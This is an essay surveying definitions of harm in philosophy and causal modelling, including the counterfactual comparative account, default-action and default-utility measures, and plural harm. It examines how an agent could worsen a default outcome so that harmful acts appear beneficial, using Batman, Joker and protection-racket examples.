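# Worsening the default outcome so that harmful actions count as benefits

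## How harm is measured against a default outcome

Many definitions of harm in philosophy, law and computer science compare how a person actually fares with a default outcome, and count an act as harmful when she fares worse than the default. Authors disagree about what the default should be. Some use what would have happened without the act, some use the result of a standard course of action, and others use a level of well-being that people regard as normal.

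An agent who expects to be judged this way can improve the score without treating anyone better. Suppose a person's well-being is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent first arranges matters so that she will otherwise fall to 0.2. This is the preparatory step. The agent then takes the action that will be assessed for harm, called the scored act, which leaves her at 0.5. The scored act gets +0.3 against the new default outcome, so it looks like a benefit. Against the original default of 0.8 it gets −0.3, which matches the well-being she has actually lost.

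The definitions below were developed for other problems and take the default outcome as given. Their implications for an agent who worsens that outcome on purpose are inferences, not claims from the original sources.

### What would have happened otherwise

The most widely accepted definition of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, takes the default outcome to be whatever would have happened without the act. An event harms a person if and only if she would have been better off had it not occurred. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) build a statistical measure on this account in *Counterfactual harm*. A separate paper, *Counterfactual Harm* (2025), still describes the account as the definition in common use and contrasts it with a measure based on whole populations.

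On this account, the scored act did not harm her, which is the verdict the agent wants, because she would have ended at 0.2 without it. But the preparatory step did harm her, since she would otherwise have kept her 0.8 (assuming the agent would then have left her alone). A judge who examines the whole course of conduct will find that loss. The manoeuvre benefits the agent when a judge, a contract or a scoring rule evaluates only the later act.

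In *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, Klocksiem (2012) identifies five serious objections to the account and answers all of them, partly by arguing that comparisons with what would otherwise have happened depend on context. Ben Bradley (2012) found two problems especially serious. The first is preemption, in which a second misfortune would have struck if the first had not, so removing the first would make no difference to the victim. The second is that the account erases the line between harming someone and merely failing to benefit her, because anyone who could have improved her life and did not has left her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Bradley concluded that harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved notions.

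In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, which expands their 2022 conference paper of the same title, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024) try to rescue the notion of harm by addressing the preemption problem with a more careful theory of causation and the failure-to-benefit problem with a default utility. Their treatment of preemption is directly relevant to worsening the default, because a worsened default is also a misfortune that would otherwise occur, differing only in that the agent set it up.

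### Causal models and the cannonball

A causal model describes a situation as a set of variables linked by equations, which give the value each variable would take if others had different values. Some values, together called the context, come from outside the model, and the equations determine the rest.

Suppose a neighbour has promised to water a plant. Let W = 1 if she waters it, R = 1 if it rains, and L = 1 if the plant lives. The plant lives if she waters it or it rains, so L = W ∨ R. In a dry week when she forgets, W and R are both 0, and the plant dies. To find out what would have happened if she had watered it, the modeller sets W to 1, leaves everything else unchanged, and solves the equation again. This gives L = 1, so the plant would not have died if she had remembered. Her forgetting is therefore a but-for cause of the plant's death, where a but-for cause is an act, omission or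 other event without which the effect would not have occurred.

But-for causation fails in cases of preemption. In Bradley's example, Batman drops dead of a heart attack. A millisecond later, a flaming cannonball, which would have killed him had he still been alive, hits his body. Because he would have died anyway, the counterfactual comparative account implies that the heart attack did him no harm, which hardly anyone believes.

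Halpern's notion of actual causation, which grew out of his work with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, gets a different result by relaxing the but-for test. In the contrastive form that Beckers and colleagues use, X = x rather than X = x′ is an actual cause of outcome o rather than o′ under three conditions:

- AC1: X = x and o both really happened.
- AC2: There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if one holds them at the values they really had and changes X to x′, the outcome is o′ instead of o.
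- AC3: X contains nothing superfluous; no smaller part of it would satisfy the other conditions.

AC2 tests what difference X makes, and it lets the modeller hold a set of other variables at their actual values during the test. If that set is empty, AC2 is the but-for test.

The Batman model has five variables: H is the heart attack, C is the cannonball hitting his body, S is Batman dying of the heart attack, K is the cannonball killing him, and D is Batman being dead. The equations are S = H, K = ¬S ∧ C (the cannonball kills him only if it hits him and the heart attack has not already killed him) and D = S ∨ K. In the story H = 1 and C = 1, so S = 1, K = 0 and D = 1. If we change H to 0 and let the other variables follow from the equations, S becomes 0, K becomes 1, and Batman is still dead, which is why the but-for test fails. But K was 0 in the story, because the cannonball struck a corpse.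 If we hold K at 0 and change H to 0, D becomes 0 and Batman lives, so AC2 holds. AC1 also holds, and AC3 holds because H is a single variable, so the heart attack is an actual cause of his death.

AC2 allows the modeller to hold K at 0 only because K was actually 0. The calculation does not depend on who fired the cannon. If the person who caused the heart attack had also fired it, intending to say afterwards that Batman was doomed anyway, the equations and the answer would be the same.

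*Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) calls Halpern and Pearl's definitions the most influential account of actual causality, though it notes that some authors prefer several notions to one. These definitions let a modeller hold some facts fixed, which can make a failure to help count as a harm. Richens and colleagues describe a soldier who is drowning while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays where he is, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier, who would have died either way. Yet the modeller can hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire, and then a rescue would have saved the soldier. The officer's inaction is therefore an actual cause of the death, and it is also a harm if any death falls below the default utility. Richens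 and colleagues think this is plainly wrong, because the officer failed to help and could not have helped.

Beckers and colleagues concede that the problem of actual causation is not fully solved. They discuss a simpler, related case in which a killing results whether or not an officer gives an order, and suggest that norms about giving orders might distinguish giving the order from not giving it. They then set the matter aside as a difficulty for theories of causation in general. That is reasonable, but it leaves them with a test that finds too much harm in some cases. For someone who wants to catch a manipulator, this error is less worrying than missing harm.

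### The default action

Richens and colleagues keep closer to the counterfactual comparative account. They replace "had the act not been performed" with a comparison to a specified default action, the action whose result serves as the comparison. Write a for the actual action, ā for the default action, x for the circumstances and y for the outcome. The harm of a is then

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)),

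where the sum runs over the outcomes y* that the default action might have produced. Each term takes the utility the person would have had under the default action, subtracts the utility she has, and counts the difference only if it is positive. The probability is the chance that the default action would have led to y*, given everything that did happen. Where there is no uncertainty the formula shrinks to one subtraction. Benefit is the same expression with the subtraction reversed.

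The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Survival is 80% under both, so comparing outcomes alone does not distinguish them. With "no treatment" as the default action, treatment 1 has an expected harm of zero, because nobody who dies after it would have lived without it. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered without treatment. This difference explains why doctors prefer treatment 1. The measure was meant to be a quantity that a learning system could subtract from its objective. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) also defines the harm of an AI system's decision relative to a baseline decision.

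The definition lets the analyst choose the default action. A bystander with no duty of care does no harm by walking past a sick man, since the natural default for him is to do nothing, but a doctor who does the same causes harm because her default is the treatment that guidelines require. Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default and regard this freedom as a merit. They give the analyst a similar choice in cases of preemption. If Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have, the analyst can block the causal path that runs through Eve's reaction and measure only what Alice did directly.

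Beckers and colleagues object to both freedoms. They argue that an analyst who may choose which paths count can tailor the result. They also point out that, on this definition, an agent who performs the default action never does harm. In their example, a doctor who prescribes the standard medicine to a patient with a rare, violent allergy harms him, even though that prescription is the obvious default. Richens and colleagues reply that this confuses a baseline with a norm. No action is harmful compared with itself, and anyone who wants to know what the medicine did can compare it with no treatment.

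The reply is sound, but it shows a weakness in the definition. A default action specifies what the agent does in the comparison, but not what results from it. Suppose the default is to do nothing, and the agent has already made sure that doing nothing leaves the person at 0.2. If the scored act leaves them at 0.5, it has a harm of max(0, 0.2 − 0.5) = 0 and a benefit of 0.3. Richens and colleagues allow the default to be a whole policy, so an analyst could choose "neither the preparatory step nor the scored act" and recover a harm of 0.3, but the definition doesn't require that choice.

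### The default utility

Beckers and colleagues attach the default to the person's well-being and leave actions out of it. Their model assigns a utility u(o) to every outcome o and adds one further number d, the default utility. Only outcomes below d can be harms. An event harms a person if it meets H1 and H2, and it strictly harms her if it also meets H3:

- H1: The actual outcome lies below the default utility: u(o) < d.
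- H2: The event, rather than some alternative, was an actual cause of o rather than of a better outcome o′: u(o) < u(o′).
- H3: The alternative would not in fact have left her even worse off: u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is what would really have followed from the alternative, with nothing held fixed.

The purpose of the default d is to separate harm from failure to benefit. If someone decides not to give his golf clubs to a friend, the friend is worse off than he might have been, but the friend's default is to have no clubs, so H1 fails and there is no harm. The causal model alone is not enough to make this distinction, because people can judge one situation a harm and another not, even when both have the same equations and utilities.

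H2 is needed because an outcome worse than d is not enough to establish harm. For some diseases, the best operation brings only temporary relief. The patient ends up below full health, but it would be odd to say that a successful surgeon harmed him. Beckers and colleagues take another example from the philosophers Carlson, Johansson and Risberg. Barney takes a pill that partly cures a painful disease. Taking a second pill as well would have cured him completely, but if he had skipped the first, nothing could have helped him. If d is full health, H1 holds. But not taking the pill would only have led to something worse, so H2 fails and taking it did not harm him.

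In the opening example, take d = 0.8 and suppose that the fall to 0.2 is a separate event that the scored act prevents, as the heart attack prevented death by cannonball. That event never actually occurs, so the modeller holds it at "did not occur", removes the scored act, and finds the person at 0.8. H1 and H2 therefore both hold, and the scored act harmed her. But without the act she would really have fallen to 0.2, which is below her actual 0.5, so H3 fails and the act is a harm but not a strict harm.

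Beckers and colleagues think the two rarely differ. For them to differ, actual causation must differ from but-for causation, there must be at least three possible outcomes, and the utilities must be ordered u(o″) < u(o) < u(o′). An agent who follows the two-step pattern can deliberately create all three conditions, here with utilities 0.2 < 0.5 < 0.8. Beckers and colleagues add that in such cases someone can sensibly argue that the harm was justified because the alternative would have been worse, and a manipulator would make the same argument.

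Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, turn the conditions into an amount. For a given alternative and the better outcome o′ that goes with it, the harm is

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)).

Here u(o) is how well off the person actually is. Her position is compared with min(d, u(o′)), which is the default utility or, if lower, the utility of the contrasting outcome. Taking the minimum excludes any shortfall from d that no alternative could have made good, and any missed gain above d. The outer maximum stops the result from going negative. An event may have several alternatives and contrasting outcomes, and its harm is the largest amount that any of them yields. If the event did not cause the outcome, the harm is zero. In the opening example the harm is min(0.8, 0.8) − 0.5 = 0.3, the whole of her loss. The paper leaves H3 aside on the ground that it rarely plays a role,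 but notes that one could define an amount of strict harm by setting it to zero wherever H3 fails. The manipulator's strict harm would then be zero instead of 0.3.

The two treatments show how much this differs from using a default action. With d set at the utility of being cured, Beckers and colleagues find that treatment 2 harms 20% of patients and treatment 1 harms 16%. The 16% arises because a fifth of patients die after treatment 1, and treatment 2 would have saved 80% of them. Richens and colleagues regard this as a mistake, since in medicine a drug's harm is normally measured against a placebo, and a drug is not called harmful because another would have suited the patient better. Beckers and colleagues answer that if "no treatment" is the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. Medical usage favours Richens and colleagues on this point. For detecting manipulation, though,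 the wider comparison has an advantage, because spoiling one fallback does not spoil every alternative.

To cover benefit as well as harm, Beckers and colleagues replace the single number d with an interval [d_h, d_b]. Utilities below d_h are harms, utilities above d_b are benefits, and anything between them is neither. If guests at a child's birthday party usually bring something worth 15 to 20 dollars, a cheaper present harms the child, a more expensive one benefits the child, and one in the usual range does neither. Harm is defined as before, with d_h in place of d. Benefit is defined symmetrically, so its amount is max(0, u(o) − max(d_b, u(o′))), where o′ is now a worse outcome. As long as d_b is at least 0.5, the agent in the opening example therefore cannot claim a benefit of 0.3 for leaving someone at 0.5, however much lower her utility would otherwise have been.

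All this depends on how d is chosen. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* says that many factors can go into a good default and gives no "general recipe" for choosing one. People who disagree about whether a doctor harms a suffering patient by ending his life may be disagreeing about d. *Quantifying Harm* leaves the factors that determine d to future empirical and philosophical work. It cites experiments by Rigoli and colleagues in which people chose differently between identical gambles depending on whether the experimenters had presented the context as low or high in value. Rigoli and colleagues thought that the context had changed what people wanted. Beckers and colleagues suggest that a shift in the default utility would explain the results just as well. If they are right, the level that people treat as normal changes with the setting, and whoever controls the setting has some control over d.

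Measuring harm against a threshold also leaves out whatever happens above it. Richens and colleagues imagine that Alice steals a sum from Bob's account and that his colleague Eve, out of pity, gives him the same sum. If Bob's default is what he had at the start, he ends no worse off than his default, so H1 fails and the theft did not harm him. Beckers and colleagues accept this. They say that harm in their sense is morally neutral, since even a forest fire can cause it, and that the complaint against Alice concerns blame. Their position is consistent, but it means that the definition alone is not grounds for condemning a person for what she tried to do.

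### What an agent can worsen

The formulas contain three quantities that an agent might lower before acting, though not every definition depends on all three. The numbers below come from applying the formulas to the opening example, with d = 0.8, a best contrasting outcome of 0.8 and an actual outcome of 0.5.

An agent can worsen what would otherwise happen to a person. Suppose an action leaves her with a utility of 0.5, when she would otherwise have had 0.8. If the agent first lowers that 0.8 to 0.2, the action counts as a benefit on the counterfactual comparative account, and also on the default-action account if the default is to do nothing further. Under the default-utility definition, the action is no longer a strict harm but is still a harm of 0.3, provided that the model contains some event or alternative through which she could still have had 0.8.

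The agent can also target that proviso by worsening the best outcome still reachable. If no alternative would leave her above 0.6, whichever actual facts are held fixed, the harm of the scored act falls to min(0.8, 0.6) − 0.5 = 0.1. If none would leave her above 0.5, H2 fails and the harm is zero, even though d is unchanged.

The remaining option is to lower the default utility itself. If an agent gets others to regard 0.6 as her normal condition, the harm again falls to 0.1. If they regard 0.5 as normal, H1 fails, and neither the scored act nor the preparatory step counts as a harm.

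## The Joker's tear gas: an agent whose own alternative is worse

The default outcome can be bad without the agent arranging anything, because the agent would otherwise have done something worse. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2022) describe such a case in *Causal Accounts of Harming*. The Joker sprays tear gas into one of Batman's eyes. If he hadn't, he would have sprayed both, although he could have left Batman alone.

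Suppose Batman's well-being is 1 with no gas in his eyes, 0.6 with gas in one eye and 0.2 with gas in both. He ends at 0.6, which is 0.4 higher than if the Joker had gassed both eyes, as he otherwise would have, and 0.4 lower than if the Joker had walked away.

The counterfactual comparative account uses the comparison that favours the Joker. On the usual philosophical reading, "if he had not sprayed one eye" refers to the closest possible world in which he doesn't, meaning the one most like the actual world. In that world he has the same character, the same grudge and the same can, so he sprays both eyes. Spraying one eye therefore counts as a benefit of 0.4.

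The general problem is that the default depends on what the agent would otherwise do, so an agent with a worse disposition gets a better score. Suppose the Joker spends a month working himself into such a rage that he would now kill Batman (utility 0) if he didn't spray one eye. The same spray now scores +0.6, though it hurts Batman's eye exactly as much as before. Looking at the whole course of conduct helped in the opening example, but it doesn't help here. If the Joker had skipped the month of rage, he would still have sprayed one eye, so the month did Batman no harm either.

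Norcross (2005) discusses a similar case in *Harming In Context*, in which Bobby Knight gets angry with a philosopher called Phil and chokes him. Knight has been taking anger management classes, and without them he would have dismembered Phil, so on the counterfactual comparative account the choking benefits Phil. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, quotes Bradley's point that a person could make his violent acts beneficial merely by "becoming a rage-filled lunatic".

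### Every alternative instead of the closest one

The definition that Beckers and colleagues use requires only that some alternative open to the Joker would have led to a better outcome, regardless of what he would otherwise have done. They model his choice as a variable TG, the number of eyes he sprays (0, 1 or 2). In the story TG = 1. If we change it to 0, Batman's utility rises from 0.6 to 1.

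With the default utility d set at 1 (Batman unharmed), H1 holds because 0.6 is below 1, and H2 holds because spraying one eye rather than none caused the worse outcome. H3 holds because leaving Batman alone would not have made him worse off. The act is therefore a strict harm of min(1, 1) − 0.6 = 0.4. The calculation holds no facts fixed, so it needs only but-for causation. Neither the Joker's preference for spraying both eyes nor a month of rage would change the result.

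Comparing with every alternative would, on its own, turn almost every failure to benefit into a harm. For example, a stranger who walks past a woman in the street could have handed her ten dollars. The default utility d excludes such cases, because H1 fails if d is her well-being without the money. The default utility also doesn't depend on the Joker's temper, at least as long as people don't come to regard one stinging eye as Batman's normal condition.

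The choice of which alternatives to include in the model remains open. Beckers and colleagues discuss a case from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin in which Veronica pulls Betty out of a river and breaks her arm. If the only options are this rescue and no rescue, the rescue doesn't harm Betty. If the modeller adds a rescue that leaves the arm intact, the actual rescue harms Betty if the default d is the utility of being safe and uninjured, but not if d is the utility of drowning. They say that reasonable people can disagree about which alternatives to include and which default to use.

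The Joker's case also depends on which options he has. Suppose he cannot leave Batman alone, so that TG can only be 1 or 2. Then no alternative is better than what he did, H2 fails, and spraying one eye is not a harm. That may be the right answer for a genuine compulsion. But it also lets an agent avoid a verdict of harm by removing his own better option, or by persuading the modeller that he never had it. Being unwilling to take an option shouldn't count as lacking it. An agent who wants this excuse therefore has to give up control, for instance to a device that carries out the threat for him, rather than just acquire a bad character.

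### The Riddler's can

In Carlson, Johansson and Risberg's second version, the Joker has only enough gas for one of Batman's eyes. Another villain, the Riddler, has his own can and is tempted to spray the other eye, but decides that one eye is enough. They stipulate that if Batman had not ended up with gas in exactly one eye, it would have been because the Riddler had sprayed the other one as well. They also stipulate that if the Joker had not sprayed at all, the Riddler would have left Batman alone.

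These stipulations are a problem for the view that an act harms someone when it causes a state he would have been better off without. The Joker caused the state "gas in exactly one eye". Without that state, Batman would have had gas in both eyes and a utility of 0.2, so on this view the state is not bad for him and the Joker did no harm. The mistake is to ask what would have happened without the state, when the question was about the act.

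Beckers and colleagues compare outcomes of the act. Let J be 1 if the Joker sprays, and let the outcome be the number of eyes with gas in them. They hold fixed that the Riddler did not spray, change J to 0, and get no gas in either eye, so the harm is again 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. They say other accounts have difficulty because, without the Joker's act, the Riddler would have sprayed both eyes. But in the story, he would have left Batman alone. Holding his inaction fixed therefore makes no difference, and even the plain counterfactual comparative account gives a harm of 0.4 when applied to the Joker's act.

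The case they seem to have in mind is closer to manipulation. Suppose the Riddler would have sprayed both of Batman's eyes if the Joker had not sprayed one. The counterfactual comparative account then gives a benefit of 0.4. The default-utility definition still gives a harm of 0.4, because the modeller can hold the Riddler's inaction fixed. But the harm is no longer strict, because H3 fails: without the Joker's act, Batman's utility would have fallen to 0.2.

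This differs importantly from the original tear-gas case, where the Joker himself would have done the worse thing and the harm was strict. If a judge penalises only strict harm, the Joker does better by recruiting the Riddler, who would do the worse thing, than by becoming disposed to do it himself.

Richens and colleagues give two cases with this structure. In one, Alice steals one of Bob's two dollars, which stops a better thief, Eve, from taking both. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots him to spare him the pain. The equations are identical, yet most people would say that the theft harmed Bob, while Carlson and colleagues judge that the shot did not. To account for this difference, Richens and colleagues count only Alice's direct effect on Bob in the theft, which gives a harm of one dollar, but include the shot's effect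 on what Eve does in the shooting, which gives no harm. On the default-utility definition, both acts are harms and neither is a strict harm.

The choice between the two measures depends on why Alice acted, and she fired because of what Eve would do. The Joker could likewise say that he sprayed because of what the Riddler would do. If he had secretly hired the Riddler, that would even be true at the moment he sprayed. An analyst would have to know about the hiring to reject the excuse.

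### Other ways of choosing the comparison

Norcross's own answer to the Knight case is that an act harms someone if it leaves her worse off than the appropriate alternative would have, and that the conversational context determines which alternative is appropriate. In most conversations about the Joker, that alternative would be leaving Batman alone, which gives a harm of 0.4.

Norcross (2025) defends this view in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* with the example of a panel of buttons. An agent presses button 99, and a victim suffers terribly. Any lower button would have caused less pain, down to none for button 0, while pressing nothing would have caused slightly more than button 99. Norcross thinks button 0 would be the appropriate alternative in nearly every conversation, because strong moral concerns help determine the context and few people accept suffering that is so easy to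 prevent.

The example is aimed at Eggleston (2025), who defends a fixed comparison in *Some Acts Really Harm*. Eggleston considers two versions, which compare the act with what would have happened if the agent had been inactive or absent. Both keep the Joker's temper from affecting the comparison, since an inactive or absent Joker sprays nobody. But both also imply that pressing button 99 benefits the victim. Eggleston accepts this and adds that the benefit earns the agent little moral credit. Norcross replies that the supposed benefit then has no bearing on how anyone should judge the choice.

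The panel also shows how an agent could exploit a fixed comparison. If he builds it so that doing nothing is the worst option, he can press 99 and claim to have benefited the victim. Comparing his act with his absence counts it as a harm only if someone else would have stepped in. Norcross adds such a person, called Back-Up, who would have pressed button 0 but wanders off on seeing the agent at the controls. The agent then harms the victim compared with being absent but benefits her compared with doing nothing. An agent who knew which test would apply could build the panel where nobody else would step in.

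Norcross's test is harder to exploit in a case this blatant, but the Joker could still try to influence the conversation by talking constantly about the second eye and how lucky Batman was to keep it. Moral concern would probably prevent this from working. It would give less protection where people don't already agree on what the agent ought to have done, as in a commercial negotiation, where whoever frames the discussion could shift the comparison. Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, argues that reasonable people disagree about which alternatives are appropriate, and that Norcross needs to explain why a given context selects one of them. He prefers a contrastive approach, which would let us say that the Joker harmed Batman rather than leaving him alone, and benefited him rather than spraying both eyes. Both statements are true, but a rule against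 harm would still have to specify which comparison it uses.

Hanna instead keeps the counterfactual comparative account for mere events and adds a separate principle for free acts, on which a free act harms someone overall if she would have been better off in the closest world where the agent does not freely perform an act *of that type*. The agent's fundamental intentions determine the type. These are the intentions that best explain both what he did and what he would otherwise have done. Knight's fundamental intention was to hurt Phil. He also meant to restrain himself, but only in how he hurt Phil. So we should compare the choking with a world where Knight doesn't try to hurt Phil at all, and by that comparison the choking is a harm. By the same reasoning, the Joker harms Batman by 0.4, however much worse off Batman would otherwise have been.

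A harder case for Hanna is one in which Knight kicks Phil because only then will Knight feel sorry for him and not steal his savings. Knight seems to intend the kick to protect Phil. Hanna thinks it depends on whether Knight can control what he will do later. If he can, and is merely unwilling to leave Phil alone, his real intention is to steal or kick, and the kick is a harm. If he can't, the kick protects Phil and benefits him overall. Hanna compares this with a case in which kicking Phil is the only way to stop someone else from stealing the savings.

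Hanna's principle handles a bad disposition well, because the agent can't make his action count as a benefit by wanting to do something worse. It is more vulnerable when an agent deliberately gives up control. If Knight took a drug that he knew would make him uncontrollable, and then choked Phil as the only way to avoid dismembering him, the principle would count the choking as a benefit. Taking the drug was a free act that a judge could find harmful, but only by assessing it separately. Intentions are also hard to check, and the Joker has good reason to misreport his. De Villiers-Botha (2018), in a paper also titled *Harm*, argues that Hanna's defence fails and that the omission and preemption problems have the same root cause.

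According to Thieme (2024), the trouble arises because the counterfactual comparative account judges every act by the same criterion. In *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, he argues that situations raise prudential questions, about what is good for the person concerned, and that only some acts, the relevant alternatives, bear directly on them. For Batman, the natural question is whether the Joker will gas him or leave him alone, which makes leaving him alone relevant. Whether an agent could manipulate this account's verdicts depends on what determines the question. If it is whatever question the people in the situation take seriously, the Joker could reduce it to "one eye or both?" by frightening them enough. If it depends on the acts actually open to him, frightening people would not change it, and he would again have to remove his own better option.

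### The drowning soldier and the two soldiers

Richens and colleagues object that the default-utility definition also counts innocent people as doing harm, such as the officer on the bank who could not have saved his drowning soldier from the sharpshooters. They conclude that actually causing a bad outcome is necessary for harm but not sufficient. Their own measure assigns the officer zero harm, since the soldier dies whatever the officer chooses.

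Restricting attention to strict harm doesn't avoid the problem. The soldier's utility is 0 whether or not the officer attempts a rescue. H3 excludes only cases in which the alternative would have been worse, so it doesn't exclude this tie, and the officer strictly harms him. Beckers and colleagues accept the same consequence in a case modelled on *Sophie's Choice*, where someone must choose which of two children will live. Either choice counts as a strict harm, because the modeller can hold the chosen child's survival fixed and then let the other child survive as well.

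The objection doesn't affect the original tear-gas verdict, because that verdict didn't require holding any fact fixed. It applies to the revised Riddler case, where the modeller must hold the Riddler's inaction fixed. Doing so reveals the harm done by a Joker who hired the Riddler, but it also makes the officer count as doing harm.

In their 2024 paper, Beckers and colleagues respond with a simpler case. An officer is deciding whether to order two soldiers to shoot a suspected enemy. One soldier is loyal and will obey. The other is a spy who will do the opposite of what the officer says, so one of them will kill the man either way. If the officer gives no order, the spy shoots. Holding fixed that the loyal soldier did not shoot, if the officer had given the order, the spy would have held his fire and the man would have lived. So withholding the order caused the death. If the officer does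 give the order, the same reasoning with the soldiers' roles exchanged shows that giving it caused the death.

People readily accept that an officer who orders the shooting caused the death, but they are much less willing to say the same of one who withholds the order. The causal structure is the same in both cases, so Beckers and colleagues suggest that norms about giving orders explain the difference. That suggestion doesn't clear the officer on the riverbank. Norms may even count against him, because Richens and colleagues stipulate that he has a responsibility to help if he can.

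Another example from Richens and colleagues shows that comparing an action with every alternative can also count too much as harm when no facts are held fixed. Alice decides not to give Bob one of her golf clubs. She doesn't know that Eve is planning to rob him and would be too frightened to do it if he were holding the club. Eve robs him. By this comparison, Alice harmed Bob by keeping the club, because he is now below his default and giving it to him would have prevented the robbery. Richens and colleagues regard her decision as a mere failure to benefit him.

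Beckers and colleagues defend the verdict that Alice harmed Bob. They argue that her choice led to him being robbed, which is different from leaving him without a club. Since they treat harm as morally neutral, saying that she harmed him doesn't mean that she is to blame. They add that anyone who wants harm by human beings to carry a moral judgement would need one analysis for people and another for natural events.

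The argument is persuasive as an account of the word "harm", and it makes the verdicts on Alice and the officer easier to accept. It fits less well with their hope that regulators of autonomous systems will use the definition. A regulator who penalised every harm in this neutral sense would penalise both the officer on the riverbank and a Joker who had hired the Riddler. To treat them differently, the regulator would have to ask who put the sharpshooters there and who hired the Riddler.

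## A protection racket with an automatic penalty

A Joker who hires the Riddler needs an accomplice to do the worse thing, but a machine can do it instead. Suppose a racketeer rigs a shop with a device that will burn it down at midnight unless he has taken a fee from the owner by then. He takes the fee, so the shop doesn't burn.

Let C = 1 if he sets the device, A = 1 if he takes the fee, and R = 1 if there is a fire. The fire breaks out exactly when he has set the device and has not taken the fee, so R = C ∧ ¬A. The owner's utility is 0.8 if he leaves her alone, 0.5 if she loses the fee and 0.2 if she loses the shop. He would have taken the fee by force even if he had never set the device. Her utility depends on his two steps as follows.

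| | He takes the fee | He doesn't take the fee |
|---|---|---|
| **He sets the device** | 0.5 (what happened) | 0.2 |
| **He doesn't set the device** | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The example is a constructed one, and the verdicts on it are inferences.

On the counterfactual comparative account, neither setting the device nor taking the fee harms the owner. Without the device, she would still have lost the fee and ended at 0.5, so setting it made no difference to her. If he had set it but not taken the fee, the shop would have burned and left her at 0.2, so taking the fee benefited her by 0.3. Yet she is 0.3 worse off than if he had done neither.

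In the opening example, a judge could find the missing harm by looking back at the preparatory step, because the agent would otherwise have left the person alone. That doesn't work here, because the racketeer would have taken the fee by force if he had not set the device, so setting it does not count as harming the owner. If she had paid only because she feared the fire, he could not have got the fee without the device, and setting it would have harmed her by 0.3.

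### Harm by both steps together

Philosophers know this pattern from cases in which either of two causes would be enough to produce a bad result. In Derek Parfit's example, X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him, so neither made him worse off, given the other. Parfit suggested that X and Y harm him together. Neil Feit turned this suggestion into a principle about events, which Jedenheim Edling (2021) quotes and examines in *A new principle of plural harm*. Several events together harm a person if she would have been better off had none of them occurred, and if they are the smallest collection of which this is true. Requiring the smallest collection excludes unrelated events, such as Fred Astaire dancing nearby, because the two shots meet the condition without them.

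Setting the device and taking the fee together fit the principle. If neither had happened, the owner would have been at 0.8. Removing only the device leaves her at 0.5, and removing only the fee leaves her at 0.2, so no smaller set of actions satisfies the principle. Together, the two actions harmed her by 0.3.

Petersson (2018), in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, argues that this answer rests on the wrong comparison. In his example, a journal rejects a paper if either of two reviewers recommends rejection, and both do. Each would have done so whatever the other did. So if they had not *both* recommended rejection, one of them still would have, and the paper's author would have been no better off. Feit considers what would have happened if neither had recommended rejection, which is a more distant possibility. Likewise, if the racketeer had not both set the device and taken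 the fee, he would still have done one of the two, and the owner would have ended at 0.5 or 0.2.

Petersson suspects that the word "together" misleads people by bringing to mind accomplices in a murder, each of whom would have pulled out if the other had. The racketeer did have a plan, but in the story he would have taken the fee even without the device, so his steps do not depend on each other in that way. Feit can reply that his principle is stated in terms of the possibility in which none of the events occurs, and that he is free to choose it. Petersson answers that Feit then gives up the idea that harming someone means making a difference for the worse, which was the reason for accepting the counterfactual comparative account. Petersson keeps that idea and drops plural harm. He must therefore accept that none of the racketeer's acts, alone or together, harmed the owner, and that any complaint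 against the racketeer has to rest on something other than harm.

Dividing the work between two people causes a separate problem. Suppose an accomplice collects the fee, and would have stayed at home if there had been no device. Setting the device then harms the owner by itself, since without it there would have been no fee and no fire. Feit's principle counts only the smallest collection of events that meets his condition, and setting the device meets it alone, so the accomplice's act is not counted as part of the harm. Jedenheim Edling found this gap in a case of Norcross's. X tricks a man into drinking a slow poison, and the bitter taste sends him to a soda machine, where Y is waiting for someone to shoot and kills him. Without the poison there would have been no shooting, so on Feit's principle only X's act counts.

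Jedenheim Edling replaces the requirement that the collection be the smallest with the requirement that no event in it, had it occurred without the others, would have left the person better off than she actually is. Collecting the fee without any device would have left the owner at 0.5, which is no better, and setting the device without collecting the fee would have left her at 0.2, so the accomplice's act counts again.

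Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Plural harm*, argue that both principles lead to contradictions when combined with the rule, which Feit and Jedenheim Edling accept, that a collection of harms is itself a harm. The paper's example is a man who takes two pills for a headache. Together the pills cure it but give him heartburn, and either one alone would have cured it without the heartburn. Each pill harms him, since he would have been better off without it, so the two together harm him. But the two together also benefit him, because he would still have the headache if he had taken neither. This is a contradiction because nothing can be both harmful and beneficial to the same person overall.

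A racketeer can produce the same contradiction in reverse. Suppose that without the device he would have had to smash his way in, and the damage would have left the owner at 0.2. Setting the device now benefits her by 0.3, and so does taking the fee. If benefit mirrors harm, the two steps together benefit her because each does, but they also harm her because she would have been at 0.8 if he had done neither. Feit's version with degrees combines only harms of equal size, but that restriction doesn't avoid the contradiction because the two benefits here are equal.

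Feit could deny that benefit mirrors harm, but Carlson and colleagues find that arbitrary. He could also drop the rule about combining harms. If two people each inject a victim with a substance that is harmless on its own, and the mixture kills her, each injection harms her, given the other, so the pair is not the smallest harmful collection. Without the rule, the pair would not count as a harm, although it seems an obvious example of people harming someone together.

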